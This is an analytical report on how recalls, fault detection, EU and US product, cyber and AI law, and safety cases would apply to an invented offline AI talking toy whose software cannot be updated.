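Even 50% may be too high an estimate for a toy. That figure comes from recalls in which the company could reach all its buyers, and many of those products were probably expensive. CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012) cites a British review from 2000 in which products costing less than £10 usually had return rates below 10%, compared with 44–51% for more expensive ones.

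More recent figures are higher but incomplete. The charity Kids In Danger requested company progress reports on 96 recalls of children's products from 2022 for *Recall Reality* (2024) and received 34 that it could use. On average, companies had corrected 22% of the units held by consumers. *Recall Reality* gives the average for all units as 46% in one place and 43% in another, and individual recalls ranged from 0% to 100%. Companies had blocked the release of 23 reports, and those recalls were on average 4.7 times as large as the ones with usable data. For example, seventeen months of reports were available for a recall of 84 baby mirrors, but none for a recall of 2.2 million baby rockers. If small companies find their customers more easily, 22% is too high an estimate for a fleet of 100,000 devices.

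The 65% may also be too high. Kids In Danger argued after the workshop that recalls with poor returns stay open longer, which keeps them out of statistics on closed cases. The Commission's target response rate for all consumer product recalls is now 43% for both 2025 and 2026, according to CPSC's *FY 2026 Budget Request*.

The correction rate also doesn't count some products that are no longer a hazard. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), points out that people who hear about the recall of a very cheap product may throw it away, which leaves the company with no correction to record. A rate of 6% therefore doesn't mean that 94% of the units are still in use. Nobody knows how large the error is, and the company reports behind the rate are incomplete too. In the recalls that GAO analysed, a quarter of companies had filed their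 monthly reports less than half the time. The Commission's own follow-up was uneven, and it made no checks on one recall of about 87,000 units with 11 reported injuries.

### How much harm a recall prevents

Suppose that all 100,000 toys go into use on the same day and that children use them evenly for 24 months. The maker announces a fault after two months, and everyone who is going to respond does so at once. If the correction rate is *r*, the share of harmful exchanges that still take place is

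2/24 + (22/24) × (1 − *r*).

The first term covers the two months before the announcement, and the second covers the toys that stay in use afterwards. The table applies the formula to the fault from the earlier calculations, which causes 2,920 harmful replies if nobody acts.

| Response to the recall | Correction rate | Harmful exchanges remaining | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 0% | 100% | 2,920 |
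| Press release | 6% | 94.5% | 2,760 |
| Average for consumers in 2022 children's recalls | 22% | 80% | 2,330 |
| Direct contact with buyers | 50% | 54% | 1,580 |
| Every owner responds | 100% | 8% | 240 |

A recall by press release prevents little of the harm. It would prevent somewhat more if some owners threw the toy away. If 6% of owners claimed a refund and another 20% discarded the toy, 76% of the harmful exchanges would remain. But children may use a toy most when it is new, in which case more of the harm would occur before the recall. If a quarter of all use fell in the first two months, a 50% correction rate would leave 62.5% of the harm instead of 54%.

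Two months is also quick. In a typical defect case, Commission staff first decide whether the product appears hazardous and then negotiate a plan with the company. They aim to finish the first step within 85 business days and the second within 90, or about eight months in total. CPSC's *Agency Financial Report* (2026) shows that staff met each target in more than 90% of cases in fiscal 2025. If the Commission opened a case two months after the toys went on sale and took the full eight months, 71% of the harm would still occur even if every buyer were contacted directly.

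A cooperative maker can avoid most of this delay through the Commission's Fast-Track programme. The company stops selling the product immediately, and the agency aims to have corrective action under way within 20 business days in at least 90% of cases. At the other extreme, Product Safety Letter's *PIRG Urges Changes to CPSC's Recall System* (2026) describes a PIRG complaint about straps on above-ground pools that could give children a foothold. The case ran from 2011 to 2025.

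A built-in end date would prevent more of the harmful exchanges than a recall. If the toy switched itself off permanently after 12 months instead of 24, half of them would never happen. The recall with direct contact leaves 54% of them, even if someone finds the fault within two months.

### Finding a fault when the toy reports nothing

With four harmful replies a day across the fleet and one complaint per 1,000 harmful replies, the maker has only a 21% chance of receiving a complaint in the first two months, and the average wait for the first one is about 250 days. A maker that treats that complaint as an isolated case could easily delay its response by most of a year.

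Staff can check a complaint about a sealed toy by putting the reported question to a unit they have kept. This is harder with a connected toy, whose model may have changed since the incident. But the parent may remember only the reply, and the sealed toy has no record of the conversation that led up to it. If the toy samples its words at random, staff may have to ask thousands of times before they hear the reported answer.

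Shops are another source. A customer returning a toy may say only that the child didn't like it, and examining the toy won't show what it said. The maker could supply a short form for customers to report anything worrying the toy said, and pay shops to send those toys back separately.

Official injury data would probably miss the problem. CPSC's *2024 Report to the President and Congress* describes a sample of hospital emergency departments that supplies almost 400,000 product-related cases a year, and a review of about 8,000 death certificates. Both record physical harm, so a sexual conversation would not appear at all. If a child ate tablets because a toy had called them sweets, the hospital might well record the tablets but not the toy. Most death certificates reach the Commission within two years of the death, by which time the toys would have worn out. The agency also received more than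 681,000 reports of harm in fiscal 2025, a third more than the year before, so a handful about strange remarks from a toy rabbit might not stand out.

Testers who buy toys in shops can find faults that parents miss, as PIRG did with Kumma. The maker should also buy its own toys, including worn second-hand ones. It should keep several units from each batch and leave some running, so ageing parts fail in the laboratory before they fail in most homes.

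The most productive source is probably the maker's own testing, continued after release on a copy of the software. If the maker ran four million realistic test exchanges a day, as many as the fleet has, it should see about four harmful replies a day. A judge model would read every one of them, whereas parents would report one in 1,000. The maker ought to have run tests like these before release, but running them afterwards is still worthwhile because the toy's answers go out of date and complaints show testers where to look.

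Recordings from volunteers could replace some of the missing usage reports. Suppose 500 families agree to use a version of the toy that records conversations. Together they would have 20,000 exchanges a day and meet the one-in-a-million fault about once every 50 days. That is a slow way to find faults, but the recordings would also show what children talk about, which the maker needs to know for all its other tests.

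### A recall plan made before sale

Some parts of a recall, most clearly buyer registration, cannot be added once the toys are in people's homes. In 1993, US rules began requiring a postage-paid registration form with every new child car seat. Registration rose from 3% to an average of 27%, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8% to 21.5%, according to the Commission's 2012 staff report. If nothing else changed, these figures imply that registered owners had about 45% of their recalled seats repaired and other owners about 13%. The figure for registered owners is close to the 50% found for direct contact, which makes both more believable.

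For the toy, assume that 50% of registered buyers and 6% of the others respond. If 27% of buyers register, about 18% of toys are corrected and 84% of the harmful exchanges remain. If 90% register, 58% of the exchanges remain. Registration cards in the box are unlikely to reach 90% of buyers, since one furniture manufacturer got them back from about 9%. Participants at the 2017 workshop suggested letting customers register at the checkout or with a QR code. The maker should ask for an email address as well as a postal one, because 18% of American children aged one to four moved house in a single year.

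Registration lets the maker reach only the first owner, so the toy also needs a batch number on its body, where it won't be thrown away with the packaging. The toy could also speak the number in a recorded phrase when switched on. Each number should identify the exact model, software and date of manufacture. If only the first of five batches of 20,000 has the fault, the maker then doesn't need to contact the other 80,000 families.

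The maker should also write down in advance what would make it stop selling, because once a toy is selling well there will always be a reason to wait for more evidence. The trigger might be one confirmed reply that could lead to a child's death, or three complaints about the same subject. Stopping sales does far more good if the maker has been selling slowly. At 5,000 toys a month, only 10,000 would be in homes after two months. Even if no owner returned one, those toys would give about 290 harmful replies over their lifetimes, which is nearly as good a result as selling the full fleet and having every owner respond to a recall.

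But a fleet that small would have given only about 12 harmful replies by the time the maker needed to act, probably too few to produce a complaint. A slow launch therefore helps only if the maker uses the time to test heavily.

Spare toys from the original production run can't replace toys with a faulty model, because they contain the same model. If the weights are built into the chip, replacements require a new chip, which would take two months even at the speed Taalas claims, and then another round of safety tests. Delays also occur with much simpler products. Product Safety Letter (2026) reports that a parents' group worried about a possible four-month wait for a remedy after a dresser recall. If half of the toy's owners responded to the recall but kept using the toy for four months while they waited, 62.5% of the harmful exchanges would remain instead of 54%.

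A refund avoids the wait, and owners may prefer it to a repair. *New KID Reports Show Urgent Improvements Needed in the Children's Product Recall* (Kids In Danger, 2024) describes a survey in which people were less satisfied when a repair was the only remedy, and often named time and effort as reasons for not taking part in a recall.

There are good reasons to let parents disable a recalled talking toy by hand. The maker could put a marked wire inside the screwed-down battery compartment, which an adult could cut to disconnect the voice circuit permanently. The child would keep an ordinary plush rabbit, which removes one likely reason for ignoring the recall. If the maker paid refunds for photographs of the cut wire, it would have a record of each correction, and nobody would need to post the toy back. The toy would also stay silent if it were later resold at a jumble sale.

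If a maker has sold 100,000 toys at $50 each, refunding half of the buyers costs $2.5 million, while refunding 6% costs $300,000. A maker in financial trouble therefore saves money if few people hear about its recall. To remove that incentive, the maker could pay into an independent fund before sale, or buy insurance that covers the toys for their whole working life and stays valid if the company fails. Whoever runs the fund also needs a copy of the buyer list, because otherwise buyers would have to learn about the refunds from a press release.

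### When the maker closes

Embodied, an American start-up, made Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost about $800. In December 2024 it told customers that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. The robots would stop working because they relied on cloud servers for conversation. Embodied warned owners that it probably couldn't give refunds. It later offered OpenMoxie, software that lets an owner with some technical skill run a replacement server at home, but the robot first needed an update from Embodied.

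Humane's AI Pin was a $699 assistant worn on clothing. On 18 February 2025, Humane announced that it was selling most of its assets to HP and would disconnect the pins from its servers ten days later. Calls, messages and AI answers stopped working, leaving a few offline functions such as a battery check. Only customers still within the 90-day return period could get refunds. In October 2024, Humane had recalled the pin's charging case because of a fire risk. If that fault had been discovered after the shutdown, owners would have had a much harder time finding anyone to deal with it.

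Neither company closed because its AI had harmed somebody, so these cases are evidence about lost support, not safety. A sealed toy would have served the owners better because it would have kept working, but that is a disadvantage if the toy has a dangerous fault. A faulty connected toy stops working, and so stops causing harm, when its servers are shut down. If the maker of a sealed toy closed six months after launch, three-quarters of the fleet's exposure would still be to come, and there might be nobody left to run a recall.

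OpenMoxie depended on a final update, so it would not be possible for a sealed toy. It also introduces a safety risk, because families who run the servers choose the language model and its instructions, and Embodied's testing of its own service may no longer apply.

Buyers of connected products often can't find out how long support is meant to last. In *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), staff of the US Federal Trade Commission checked the web pages of 184 smart products and found no stated support period for about 89% of them. A stated period would not have helped Moxie's owners much, because its maker closed and could not have honored it.

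Accurate information is at least easy to print for a sealed toy. The box could state that nobody can update the toy, when it will switch itself off, and which independent fund pays refunds.

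## Laws and standards for products that cannot be updated

None of the main laws bans a toy simply because nobody can update it. Security laws have the most detailed rules on updates, but they generally apply to products with a data connection, which the invented toy lacks. Safety and liability laws apply to it, but they deal with the harm a product causes, not with whether its maker can correct it. The EU's AI Act comes closest to ruling out a sealed toy, though only if the toy counts as high-risk.

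### Security rules for connected products

ETSI EN 303 645 is a European security standard for consumer devices that connect to a network, such as baby monitors. It is voluntary, although governments have drawn on it for their own laws. It makes allowances for "constrained devices", whose intended use limits their memory, power or communications.

The provisions for constrained devices in the ETSI EN 303 645 standard are mild. According to jtsec's *Table requirements and provisions ETSI EN 303 645*, every manufacturer must publish how long it will support a device. For a device that cannot be updated, provision 5.3-14 recommends that the manufacturer publish the reason, as well as how and for how long it will replace the hardware. According to a checklist on the Cyber Policy Portal, provision 5.3-15 recommends that owners be able to isolate such a device, for example by taking it off the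 network. The standard also recommends that the hardware be replaceable. Under a related checklist on the same portal, constrained devices do not need automatic updates if the manufacturer explains why they are constrained.

The invented toy is outside the standard because it never joins a network, but its maker could still adopt some of these provisions. Publishing the reason for having no updates would cost almost nothing. Replacement support would help only if the new toy contained a different model. Isolation would not protect a child from the toy's bad advice, because it protects other devices on a network and the toy is already isolated. The nearest equivalent would be a way to disable the toy's voice, such as the wire that a parent can cut. The allowance for products without updates also depends on physical limits, so a maker that left out updates only to save money on servers would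 have a weak claim to it.

The UK's product security rules, in force since 29 April 2024, turn part of the ETSI standard into law. They ban easily guessed default passwords and require manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting security problems and to publish the minimum period for security updates. They don't set the length of that period. In a submission on similar rules in Australia, Thomas objected that manufacturers could still design products that cannot accept updates, which the ETSI standard discourages. The UK rules apply only to products that can connect to the internet or a network, so they don't cover the sealed toy either.

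### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is stricter, because it requires manufacturers to deal with security flaws after sale. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance did not change these dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026).

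The Act covers hardware and software whose intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which are not an official position, give examples of products it doesn't cover, including a basic calculator, a dishwasher that can't connect to anything, and an electronic toy that plays pre-recorded lights and sounds. The invented toy has no radio or data port, so it should also fall outside the Act, even though its software is far more complicated than theirs.

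A child's voice probably doesn't count as a data connection. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July guidance, explains that the source must deliberately encode digital information that the destination can decode. Charging doesn't count either, since the FAQs exclude an electric toothbrush with a wireless charging station. A USB socket that carried data as well as power probably would bring the toy within the Act. (Orrick describes the guidance as adopted, whereas cyberresilienceact.eu said in July that formal adoption had to wait for translations. It is not legally binding in either case.)

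Many offline products are still covered. The FAQs give the example of an offline text editor, which is indirectly connected through the computer it runs on. The survival assistants that run on a Mac Mini or from a USB drive are presumably covered for similar reasons.

A component can also be covered when the finished product is not. According to the FAQs, the firmware in an unconnected appliance may fall within the Act if a company sells it separately. The same might apply to a chip that holds a language model in read-only memory and is sold to toy makers. The chip's manufacturer would then be responsible for handling security flaws in a chip it could not change.

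### The duty to provide updates

Suppose the toy had a Bluetooth link, which would bring it within the Act, but kept its software in read-only memory. The Act requires that manufacturers be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates, but this is one of the product requirements that apply only where relevant. The maker could argue that updates are incompatible with the nature of the product, explain this in its risk assessment, and deal with the remaining risks another way, such as by warning users.

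That argument might not succeed. Orrick reports that manufacturers can't use cost or commercial strategy to justify leaving a risk in place, and that they may have to redesign a product if they can't otherwise control the risk. A maker that chose read-only memory because it was cheap would therefore have a weak case.

The duties for handling vulnerabilities after sale apply to every covered product, whatever its design. They include fixing vulnerabilities without delay and having a secure way to distribute updates. The European Commission accepts remedies other than patches, such as instructions for turning off the affected feature. If a very serious flaw can't be fixed, the manufacturer may have to recall the product. The FAQs describe such recalls as exceptional, but for a toy with fixed software and no settings, a recall would be the usual remedy for any serious flaw.

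Products that have already left the factory pose another problem if the manufacturer can't update them remotely before they go on sale. In *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked for effective vulnerability handling to be enough in such cases. The FAQs partly meet this request. A product must be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when the manufacturer first supplies it, rather than when a customer buys it, but the manufacturer may have to provide an update when the customer starts using it. A manufacturer can't do this if the software is fixed, so it might have to withdraw the remaining stock from sale.

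The Act's main duties apply to a product supplied by its manufacturer before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it later. The manufacturer can't modify a unit with fixed software, so such units sold before the deadline will normally stay outside those duties for as long as they last. The reporting duty still applies to them if they have a data connection.

Even for a covered toy, the Act would not require the maker to correct most harmful replies, because it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A phrase that defeats the toy's safeguards might qualify, but wrong first-aid advice in answer to an ordinary question would not. The Act leaves such risks to product safety law.

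### Reasons for requiring updates, and objections

The European Union says it adopted the Act mainly because many products have security flaws that their makers fix inconsistently or not at all, and because buyers lack the information to choose secure products. An attacker can use even an unimportant device to enter a network and reach other devices. The Act therefore treats prompt installation of security updates as one of the most important protections for users.

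These reasons are much weaker for an offline product, because an attacker can't reach it through a network or use it to reach anything else. Adding an update channel would also create a new target. The Act's examples of a severe incident include an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that a manufacturer uses for security updates. The manufacturer would also have to pay for the channel and the staff to support it, normally for at least five years unless people are expected to use the product for less time.

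These objections seem convincing for a calculator or a toy with a dozen recorded sounds, since the toy's maker can listen to every sound before selling it. But a toy with a language model can produce replies that nobody has heard, and it can harm a child without an attacker. Whether a product has a data connection is a sensible guide to its cybersecurity risk, but not to this other risk.

The test also gives makers a reason to seal their toys. The Act classes internet-connected toys that talk as "important products", which go through a stricter assessment than most. A maker that removes the connection avoids both the assessment and the duty to support the toy. If the toy stayed offline but accepted updates through a cable, the cable would count as a data connection, and the maker would take on duties that the maker of a sealed toy avoids.

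The cable adds some security risk, which is reasonable to regulate. But legislators who want toys to be correctable could keep the duties for cable-only toys light, or separately require the makers of all toys that generate speech to correct harmful replies. The second option would probably be more effective, because a maker could not avoid the duty by leaving out the cable. It would also effectively ban sealed talking toys, including any that were safer than connected ones.

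### Product safety law in the EU

EU toy law applies to both sealed and connected toys. Toy makers currently follow a 2009 directive, but a new regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will largely apply from 1 August 2030, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)* adds that existing stock that meets the old directive can stay on sale after that date. A sealed toy approved under the old rules could therefore still be in use in 2032 or later.

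Under the new regulation, toys must be safe in foreseeable use, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". A five-year-old asking about the sweets in the bathroom is surely foreseeable. The regulation also adds digital toys' effect on children's mental health to the safety assessment, which matters for sexual or frightening conversations. Cristal Standards' *EU published the regulation on the safety of toys* (2025) reports new cybersecurity rules for connected and AI toys. The general safety duty applies whether or not the maker can update the toy, so a sealed toy can comply if it is safe enough when it goes on sale. Neither the old directive nor the new regulation sets an acceptable rate of harmful replies.

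The regulation also introduces a digital product passport, an online record that people can open by scanning a code on the toy. The passport could be one of the few things about a sealed toy that its maker can still change after sale. If the maker added a recall notice, someone thinking of buying the toy second-hand could find it by scanning the code.

The General Product Safety Regulation, in force since 13 December 2024, fills gaps left by more specific laws, and its recall rules also apply to toys. In a recall, companies must directly notify all the affected customers they can identify and must normally offer them a choice of at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The maker of a sealed toy can't repair the model, so it would normally have to let customers choose between a refund and a toy from a corrected batch. The duty to notify customers makes product registration more valuable,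 because far more owners respond to direct contact than to a press release. But the maker doesn't have to find customers it can't identify, so a small company could be tempted not to collect their details.

### When the AI Act would apply

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI in a toy as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of the toy or the toy itself, and if toy law also requires an outside body to assess the toy before sale. Safety components include those whose failure endangers people's health, so a model that could tell a child to eat tablets may well qualify.

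The condition about outside assessment is harder to apply. Under the 2009 directive, a maker can assess its own toy if it follows official European standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Those standards address matters such as small parts and flammability, not conversation, so a talking toy could need outside assessment and therefore be high-risk. A maker might argue that the requirements don't extend to what a toy says. Whether they do will probably depend on guidance or court decisions.

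If the toy is high-risk, the invented design has several problems:

- The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The invented toy keeps no records. It could count its guard model's alarms without storing any speech, but the maker could read the count only if somebody returned the toy.
- People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, including by stopping it. A physical off switch meets part of this requirement, but nobody can check a reply before the child hears it. The Act does make the level of oversight depend on the risk and context, so a regulator might accept less for a toy than for a hiring system. Parents have no legal duty to supervise, because the Act's duties for users of AI don't cover personal use.
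- The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules. The maker of a sealed toy can withdraw unsold stock and announce a recall, but can't correct or disable toys in people's homes.
- The provider must collect and analyse information about the system's performance throughout its life. Complaints, volunteer families and continued laboratory tests would supply some, but much less than a connected toy would.

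These duties don't forbid sealed toys outright. A lenient regulator might accept a sealed toy with an internal log, but probably not the toy as described. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly, so earlier sealed toys would again be exempt.

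### Rules in the United States

US federal law has no general duty to update consumer products. Children's toys must pass laboratory tests for hazards such as lead and small parts, but these tests don't cover what a toy says. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. It can't avoid this duty by ignoring complaints, because the agency also considers what a reasonable company would have known. But a sealed toy generates few complaints, so the duty may take effect late.

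Federal product safety law mainly covers death, injury and illness, so a toy that told a child to swallow a battery would clearly be a matter for the Commission, but one that discussed sex might not be.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. A toy that erases its memory when switched off might fall outside this definition. If the toy is covered, its maker needs a procedure for conversations about suicide, and the toy must regularly remind children that they are talking to AI. A timer and a recorded phrase could provide the reminders. From July 2027, however, operators must also report how often their chatbots referred users to crisis services, and the invented toy cannot report that number.

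A separate California bill, SB 867, followed the reports about toys such as Kumma. As introduced in January 2026, it proposed a four-year ban on toys containing companion chatbots, whether sealed or connected. Legislators often amend such bills heavily, so a maker should rely only on the current text.

### Liability for faults and missing updates

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless, and it expressly includes software. Compensation can cover medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

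The European Commission explains that the directive does not oblige manufacturers to provide updates, but they can be liable for a defect caused by a missing update. This liability applies only while the manufacturer still controls the product, which includes being able to supply updates. The maker of a sealed toy has no such control after sale, so sealing the toy could reduce this kind of liability.

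This makes little difference to most of the toy's faults. If the toy tells a child that tablets are sweets, the fault was in the model when the maker sold it, so nobody has to show that an update was missing. The difference matters for information that goes out of date. For example, the toy might give an emergency number that was correct at the time of sale but changed a year later. The maker of a connected toy could be liable for failing to update it, but the maker of a sealed toy could argue that the toy had no defect when it left the factory. A family could answer that the toy was badly designed from the start, because it gives advice that will go out of date and cannot be corrected. No court appears to have decided this yet.

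The maker may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For a sealed toy, this means knowledge available on the day it went on the market, while for a product that the maker still controls, it also includes knowledge gained after sale. This defence would be hard to use for a fault that longer tests would have found, since the test methods already exist.

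A claim could be hard to prove without a record of the conversation, although an expert could at least test the same model the child talked to. The directive may help, because it allows courts to ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove.

| Rule | Date | Position of the invented toy |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Voluntary | Not covered |
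| UK product security rules | Since 29 April 2024 | Not covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly from 11 December 2027 | Not covered unless it gains a data connection |
| EU toy law | New regulation from 1 August 2030 | Permitted if it is safe when sold |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Since 13 December 2024 | Permitted, with recall duties |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 August 2028 for AI in products | If high-risk, probably needs a different design |
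| Product Liability Directive | Products supplied after 9 December 2026 | Permitted, but the maker pays for harm from defects |
| US federal product safety law | In force | Permitted, with reporting and recall duties |
| California's SB 243 | Since 1 January 2026 | Possibly not covered; otherwise needs records |

### How a safety case builds its argument

None of these laws gives the maker a method for showing that an open-ended conversation is safe enough. A safety case can organise the evidence. It starts with a claim about the whole product, such as "this toy is acceptably safe for children aged five to eight at home for two years". The maker divides this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, and explains why together they justify the main claim.

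UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of self-driving cars and other autonomous products, first published in 2020. It lists subjects that the safety case has to address but doesn't prescribe a particular test or pass mark. An independent assessor checks whether the argument is complete and the evidence supports it. The standard suits the toy in one respect, because it concerns products that act without a person supervising them.

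AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, deals with a machine-learning component inside a larger system. It has six stages, and each produces part of the argument. For the software that recognises emergencies, they would work roughly as follows:

1. **Scope.** The maker describes what the software does and which hazards it is meant to control, such as a cheerful reply to a child who has swallowed a battery.
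2. **Requirements.** It turns this into something measurable, for example that the software must recognise more than 90% of emergency reports in every age group.
3. **Data.** It shows that its recordings are accurate and relevant, and that they include enough children of each age and accent.
4. **Training.** It records how it built the model and why it chose that design.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on recordings that the developers did not use.
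6. **Deployment.** It tests the software in the finished toy and checks that its assumptions about real use are correct.

This suits a detector with three possible outputs. For the rest of the toy's conversation, the maker would struggle at the requirements stage because it has no exact definition of a harmful reply. A safety case shows that this definition is missing but doesn't supply one.

### Where safety cases rely on monitoring

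A safety case contains assumptions that may turn out to be wrong. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, linked to particular claims in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt and the company must investigate. AMLAS also calls for developers to consider how they will detect and record errors once the component is in use.

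Suppose the toy's safety case assumes that children mention the bathroom cabinet once in 10,000 exchanges. A connected fleet with four million exchanges a day would produce about 400 mentions daily. If the true rate were double, there would be about 800, and the maker would notice on the first day. The maker of a sealed toy can't count mentions across its fleet, but it could recruit 500 volunteer families whose toys record their conversations. It would then expect about 60 mentions in 30 days, or 120 if the true rate were double. That difference is still large enough to reveal the mistake, provided that the volunteers are typical and the mentions don't mostly come from a few children.

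| Claim in the safety case | How a connected toy's maker could monitor it | Substitute for a sealed toy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies are rarer than a stated rate | Sample real conversations | Keep testing a copy of the software and follow up complaints |
| Children raise dangerous subjects as often as expected | Count the subjects | Record conversations in volunteer homes |
| The toy recognises emergencies throughout its life | Review missed emergencies | Repeat the trial with worn toys |
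| Safety advice stays correct | Compare replies with current advice and update them | Give advice that won't go out of date, and build in an end date |

The substitutes for monitoring work better for common events than for rare ones. They also find problems without fixing them.

The timing of safety evidence therefore matters more for a sealed toy than for a connected product. Developers sometimes release a connected product with a safety question unresolved, limit its use at first, and monitor it to find the answer. The maker of a sealed toy can monitor a connected trial version in a similar way, but only before the main sale. If the trial doesn't show whether the toy handles questions about medicines safely, the maker should remove its ability to discuss medicines or delay the release.
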